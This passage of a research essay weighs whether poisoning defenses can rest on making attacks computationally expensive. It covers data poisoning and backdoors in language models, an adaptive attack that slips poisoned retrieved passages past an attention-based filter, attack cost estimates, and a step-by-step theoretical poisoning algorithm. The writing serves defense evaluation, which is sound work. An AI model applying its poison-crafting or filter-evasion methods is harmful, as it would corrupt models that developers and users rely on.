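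The result is a serious warning about filters, but the test conditions favored the attacker. One of the 11 defenses was a control that removed a random tenth of the data. In the main tests every fine-tuning example was poisoned, which defeats methods that look for an unusual minority. Some defenses still reduced the effect considerably. Paraphrasing cut the rate at which GPT-4.1 mini named Ronald Reagan as its favorite from 78% to 24%, and a classifier trained on real poisons stopped the attack completely for one of the four targets.

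### A lower bound on the danger

The pretraining experiments give a lower bound on what attackers can do. Souly and colleagues showed that 250 documents of a particular kind are enough and that 100 are not, but they did not rule out that a different set of 100 could work. Muhamed and colleagues' fine-tuning results suggest that the choice of documents could matter a great deal, though nobody knows whether it matters as much in pretraining.

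Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) also note in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that almost all the attacks they reviewed insert or replace text, so researchers know little about what an attacker could achieve by deleting it.

The bound may be fairly tight for a pipeline with no filters, where the attacker can include many open examples of the unwanted behavior. These open poisons have usually worked better than optimized ones. Direct insertion beat *Winter Soldier*, and copies of the target image usually beat Infusion. Optimization is more useful when a defense removes open examples or when the attacker can place only a few documents.

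Those conditions also matter most for testing defenses, but the large experiments have hardly covered them. Researchers have mostly tested defenses on large language models against poisons that people or other models wrote without optimizing them against the defense.

Researchers could begin to close this gap with smaller models. Bouaziz and colleagues trained their 135-million-parameter models in 8 GPU-hours each. At 600 to 700 training runs, an exact attack on a model of that size would take about 5,000 GPU-hours, or somewhat more because metagradients need slower arithmetic. An attack on their 1.4-billion-parameter model, which took 128 GPU-hours to train, would take about 80,000 GPU-hours.

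## Is a defense worth having if it only makes attacks expensive?

If a GPU-hour rents for $2, an exact attack on one of Bouaziz and colleagues' 135-million-parameter language models would cost about $10,000, and one on their 1.4-billion-parameter model about $160,000. An exact attack on the 13-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would cost around $18 million. A hobbyist can't afford any of these attacks, but a criminal group could afford the $10,000 one and a government could afford the $18 million one.

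Small image classifiers are much cheaper to attack. Ilyas and Engstrom needed 15 minutes per metagradient on CIFAR-10, so a hundred attack steps would take 25 hours and cost $50.

The table compares the computation needed to craft one set of poisons. The times are measurements from the papers, and the numbers of training runs are estimates from published counts of steps and epochs.

| Attack | Cost in training runs of the victim | Reported time |
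|---|---|---|
| Documents written by a rule, for language models | Almost 0 | – |
| Feature collision | – | 40 seconds |
| Bullseye Polytope | – | 100 seconds |
| Gradient matching on ImageNet, with a downloaded network | Under 0.1 | Under 4 GPU-hours |
| Gradient matching on CIFAR-10, including the clean network | 2–2.5 | – |
| Sleeper Agent, one surrogate retrained four times | 2.5 | – |
| Sleeper Agent, four surrogates retrained four times | 10 | – |
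| MetaPoison on CIFAR-10 | 37–45 | 6 GPU-hours |
| Search for good combinations of ready-made fine-tuning poisons, using short trial runs | About 120 | – |
| Exact metagradients, 100 steps | 600–700 | – |

### The case for raising the price

Much of ordinary security works by making attacks take more time and effort. Safes are rated by how many minutes they can resist a skilled burglar with tools. Websites store passwords using deliberately slow functions, so an intruder who steals the password file needs far longer to guess them. Both defenses are useful even though someone with enough time could defeat them.

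Good counts of real poisoning attempts don't seem to exist, but attackers with small budgets probably far outnumber those with large ones. If so, a defense that stops rule-written poisons and published attack code blocks most attempts. Getting past it takes expertise as well as money, since somebody has to design an adaptive attack before anyone can pay to run it.

A poisoner also pays in advance for an uncertain result. The victim may use a different architecture than the attacker planned for, filter out the poisoned pages or never collect them. Given that risk, raising the cost of an attack from $10 to $10,000 may deter some attackers.

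The defense doesn't need to last very long, either, because a poison has to be in place before the victim trains. A defense that holds for two years protects the models trained in those two years, even if the attack later takes little computing. Encryption may need to last longer, because an eavesdropper can record a message today and break it in twenty years.

*Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about the computation an attack requires. The paper's defense is for systems in which a language model answers questions from retrieved web passages, some of which an attacker may have written. A filter measures how much attention the model gives each passage while answering, and removes passages that receive an unusually large share. The attacker poisons retrieved text rather than training data, but the same reasoning applies.

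Choudhary and colleagues also built an adaptive attack, which rewrites the poisoned passage to produce the attacker's answer while keeping attention evenly spread. It succeeded up to 35% of the time. They consider it impractical at scale because it takes about 1,000 times as long as the basic attacks, or up to 10,000 seconds per question, and requires access to the model and the other passages.

At $2 an hour, 10,000 seconds on one graphics card cost less than $6. That would seriously hinder an attacker who wants to corrupt the answers to a million questions, but not one who cares about a single question.

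### The case against

The adaptive attack took so much computing that Choudhary and colleagues tested the defense against it on only 20 questions per dataset, instead of their usual 100. If each question counts once, 35% is seven successes in 20, with a 95% confidence interval of 15% to 59%. Testing 100 questions on all four of their datasets could have taken 46 days on one card for each language model.

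Defenses that increase the computation an attack needs are generally also harder to test. An attacker has to compute only one set of poisons, while an evaluator has to compute enough sets to measure a success rate. A developer could therefore adopt a weak defense because nobody had enough computing power to find the weakness. In their survey, Cinà and colleagues describe the complexity of the bilevel problem as an open obstacle to fair and scalable evaluation.

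One set of poisons can also reach many victims. If an attacker spends $160,000 on poisons for a public dataset and 1,000 developers train on it, the cost is $160 per victim. The poisons must work on many different pipelines, but attackers already optimize for transfer. Slow password functions avoid this weakness when each password has its own random salt, because the intruder must then attack every password separately.

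A better algorithm can also suddenly remove the computing barrier. Geiping and colleagues introduced a gradient matching attack later in the same year as MetaPoison, and it succeeds more often. It needs roughly a hundredth as many epochs as MetaPoison on CIFAR-10 by the published counts, though these may overstate MetaPoison's computation. For linear classifiers, the density heuristic of Cinà and colleagues made one attack about 2,500 times faster.

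These objections weaken the case for relying on an attack's cost to deter attackers, but the defense can still be worth using. If a filter stops poisons that take little computing to make and lowers accuracy by a point or two, a developer who mainly fears opportunists may well want it. A developer whose model is worth millions of dollars to an attacker should assume that somebody will pay for the adaptive attack.

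### Three claims about the same defense

People who call a defense secure because attacks require too much computing may be making any of three claims. Let $S(A)$ be the success rate of attack method $A$ against the defended pipeline, and let $C(A)$ be the amount of computing $A$ uses.

- No attack exists: $S(A) \le s$ for every method $A$ within the poison budget.
- Every attack is expensive: any method with $S(A) > s$ has $C(A) \ge c$.
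- No one has found a cheap attack: $S(A) \le s$ for every method with $C(A) < c$ that someone has tried.

Only a proof can show that no attack exists. For example, Ma and colleagues proved that differentially private training limits the damage from any attack that changes a small number of examples.

Showing that every attack takes a lot of computation also requires a proof, because the claim covers methods that nobody has invented. The NP-hardness of bilevel problems is not such a proof, because an attacker has to beat only one particular pipeline and can use any poison that works, even if it isn't the best one.

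When an approximate attack fails, it shows only that no one has found an attack that works with little computing. Even that evidence is weak if few people have tried, or if none of them adapted the attack to the defense. Yang et al. and Liu et al. argued that adapting attacks to EPIC and FRIENDS would take too much computing, which is a claim about every attack, but they tested only a few.

Cryptographers also rely on attacks requiring a lot of computation, but they usually have better evidence for this. For many systems, they can prove that anyone who breaks the system efficiently could also solve a particular mathematical problem that researchers have studied for years. Each bit added to a key also doubles the work of guessing it, while hardly changing the user's work. A defense that makes an attack take a hundred times as much computation therefore increases the attacker's work by less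 than adding seven bits to a key would.

Even a well-studied problem can turn out to be easy. In 2022, Castryck and Decru broke SIKE, an encryption scheme then under consideration for a US standard, in about an hour on one processor core. Cryptographers had stated the problem underlying SIKE precisely and invited others to attack it, but poisoning defenses rarely come with a problem that outsiders could study separately from the defense.

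### Can robustness to poisoning rest on a hard problem?

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, proved that it can't in one broad setting. Their attacker wants the trained model to misclassify a chosen input, and replaces some training examples with other correctly labeled ones. The theorem makes four main assumptions:

- The victim's learning algorithm is deterministic and runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.
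- The training examples are independent draws from one source.
- The attacker can draw and label further examples, and run the learning algorithm as often as they like.
- Without any attack, the model already gets the chosen input wrong with probability $\mu$, taken over the random choice of training data.

The learning algorithm can include a filter, so the theorem covers many defended pipelines, and the attack needs no gradients. It works through the training set one example at a time:

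1. Draw several possible replacements for the current example.
2. For each one, fill the rest of the training set with random examples, train a model, and check the chosen input. Repeat this many times to estimate the probability of an error.
3. If the best replacement raises the probability by at least a threshold $\tau$, use it.
4. Also use it if the original example would lower the probability by at least $\tau$. Otherwise, keep the original.

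The examples left in place each change the probability by less than about $\tau$, and on average they don't lower it. Over $m$ examples, their random effects add up to around $\tau\sqrt{m}$. If $\tau$ is somewhat smaller than $\mu/\sqrt{m}$, these effects rarely bring the probability down from $\mu$ to zero. Once all the data are fixed, the deterministic learner either makes the error or doesn't, so the probability usually ends at 1. To reach an error probability $\rho$, the attacker replaces on average at most

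$$b = \frac{2}{\mu}\sqrt{m \,\ln\frac{2}{1-\rho}}$$

examples. Take 50,000 training examples and an input that clean models get wrong half the time. Raising its error rate to 90% takes at most about 1,550 replacements, or 3% of the data. If clean models get the input wrong only 1% of the time, the formula gives more than 77,000, which exceeds the whole dataset and so tells us nothing. The theorem therefore says little about the resistant targets that Xu and colleagues found, which clean networks almost always classify correctly. For a given $\mu$, the required share of the data shrinks as the dataset grows.

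An attack that runs in polynomial time can still require too much computation to carry out. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's bound on the running time of this attack grows with the twelfth power of the number of examples, and 50,000 to the twelfth power is about $2 \times 10^{56}$. Their theorem rules out a cryptographic guarantee in this setting, meaning one that would make the attacker's computation grow faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. It doesn't rule out a defense that multiplies the computation by a hundred or a billion. As stated, it also doesn't cover a victim who trains with a secret random seed.

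Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, reached a more hopeful result for attacks on finished models. They start with any classifier that can be fooled by small changes to its input, and design a related task in which every input carries a digital signature. The new classifier checks the signature and refuses to answer if it is invalid, so an attacker who alters the input has to forge a new one. An attacker with unlimited computing can do this by trying every possible signature, but an efficient attacker can't if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

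Garg and colleagues also built a task for classifiers that must always answer. The error rate stays near zero against efficient attackers but rises to about one half against attackers with unlimited computing power. Conversely, they proved that any such gap in error rate implies that some problems in NP are hard on average.

The two papers are compatible. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's attack on finished models requires the parts of an input to be statistically independent, and a signature violates that requirement because it depends on the rest of the input. Their poisoning attack requires independence only between training examples, which is a standard assumption in machine learning. Hardness therefore looks less promising as a protection against poisoning than against attacks on finished models.

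The signature construction doesn't transfer to scraped training data either, because anyone can generate a fresh key and sign a new example in Garg and colleagues' task. A poisoner who adds whole examples can therefore sign them all correctly. Garg and colleagues also leave open whether computational hardness can protect natural tasks such as image recognition.

Computational hardness could even favor the attacker. Choudhary and colleagues ask whether a poison could leave a trace that exists in principle but that no efficient filter can detect.

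### How long would a hundredfold barrier last?

If computing becomes $g$ times as effective each year, a defense that makes an attack take 100 times as much computing will be offset in $\ln 100 / \ln g$ years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI, October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year.

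| Source of improvement | Factor per year | Life of a hundredfold barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Training algorithms | 6 | 2.6 years |
| Computing power of chips sold | 2.5 | 5.0 years |
| Both combined | 15 | 1.7 years |

The combined figure is closer to a worst case than a forecast. Epoch AI's estimate measures how much computing the world buys, and part of the growth in that amount comes from higher spending. An attacker with a fixed budget benefits only from lower prices. If the price of a given amount of computing halved every two years, the barrier would last 13 years for that attacker.

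Better training algorithms make it cheaper to train a model of a given ability, and so cheaper to attack one through complete training runs. They don't reduce the number of training runs the attack needs, which falls only when someone improves the attack. If developers spend the savings on larger models, an exact attack on the newest model remains as hard to afford as before, while attacks on older and smaller models get cheaper.

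Further improvements of that kind seem likely. Engstrom and colleagues expect that small proxy models and fairly easy engineering could make metagradients much more efficient.

### What evaluators can do that attackers can't

An attacker can succeed without measuring a success rate. Suppose a defense cuts the success rate to 5%, and an attacker poisons the data for 20 targets, with each attack succeeding or failing independently. The probability that at least one attack works is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. An evaluator has to measure the success rate, and measure it again when the defense changes.

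However, an evaluator can legitimately make the attacker's problem easier. They know the exact pipeline, can save its state at any step, and can fix the random seed. For any pipeline,

$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\min_{\delta} L_{\text{adv}}(\delta, s)\Big] \;\le\; \min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_s\big[L_{\text{adv}}(\delta, s)\big].$$

An attacker who knows each seed in advance can choose a separate poison for it, and so can achieve at least as good an average attack loss as with the best single poison chosen without knowing the seed. A defense that withstands the best attacks with known seeds therefore also withstands real attackers, who don't know the seed.

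In practice, an evaluator finds a good poison for each seed, not necessarily the best one, so a failed search doesn't prove that no poison would work. But if the attack fails even when the evaluator knows the seed and the noise and has a larger poison budget than any real attacker would, that is much better evidence for the defense than a failure under realistic conditions. A success under these easy conditions doesn't show that a real attack would work, only what to test next.

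Smaller models and shorter training runs can also lower the cost. At $50 per attack, exact attacks on 100 CIFAR-10 targets would cost about $5,000, plus the cost of including the defense. Cost is therefore no longer a good reason to leave exact attacks out when testing defenses on small image classifiers.

### Reporting the cost of a failed attack

A paper that reports a failed attack should state how much computing the attack used, both in training-run equivalents and in GPU-hours, because a single description can mislead. Geiping and colleagues say that optimizing their poisons takes about as long as one epoch of training. This fits ImageNet, where they altered a tiny share of the images, but on CIFAR-10 the full search processes as many images as 20 epochs. Engstrom and colleagues give the length of the victim's training as 12 epochs in their main text but 18 in their table of hyperparameters,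 which would raise the total computing by half.

Readers also need to know the attack's horizon, how many surrogates the attacker trained, whether those surrogates included the defense, and which seeds the evaluator used for optimizing and for testing. An attack that follows one complete training run can use the same total compute as a very different attack that takes two steps from each of 24 surrogates.

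The most useful addition would be a curve showing how attack success changes with the amount of computing used. Souri and colleagues come close to this with their results for Sleeper Agent on an undefended network, where success levels off after about 2.5 training runs. For gradient matching, an evaluator could vary the number of restarts, which Geiping and colleagues describe as a way to use more computing to make the attack more reliable. If success against a defense is still rising at the largest budget tested, the result reflects the evaluator's budget more than the strength of the defense.

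A flat curve is better evidence that a defense works, but the curve may be flat only because the attack method can't improve further. Evaluators should therefore plot results for at least two kinds of attack, including a long-horizon attack on a small model.

Defenders could also state how much computing an attack needs in a form that others can refute. Garg and colleagues point out that their notion of robustness allows this, because an attacker who breaks it can prove it efficiently by winning a defined game. A poisoning defense could come with a claim such as "no attack using fewer than 50 training runs succeeds on more than 10% of targets at a 1% budget". Challengers would submit their poisoned datasets with code and a record of the computing used. The defender could test the success rate by training one new victim model per target, without repeating the computation used to craft the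 poisons.
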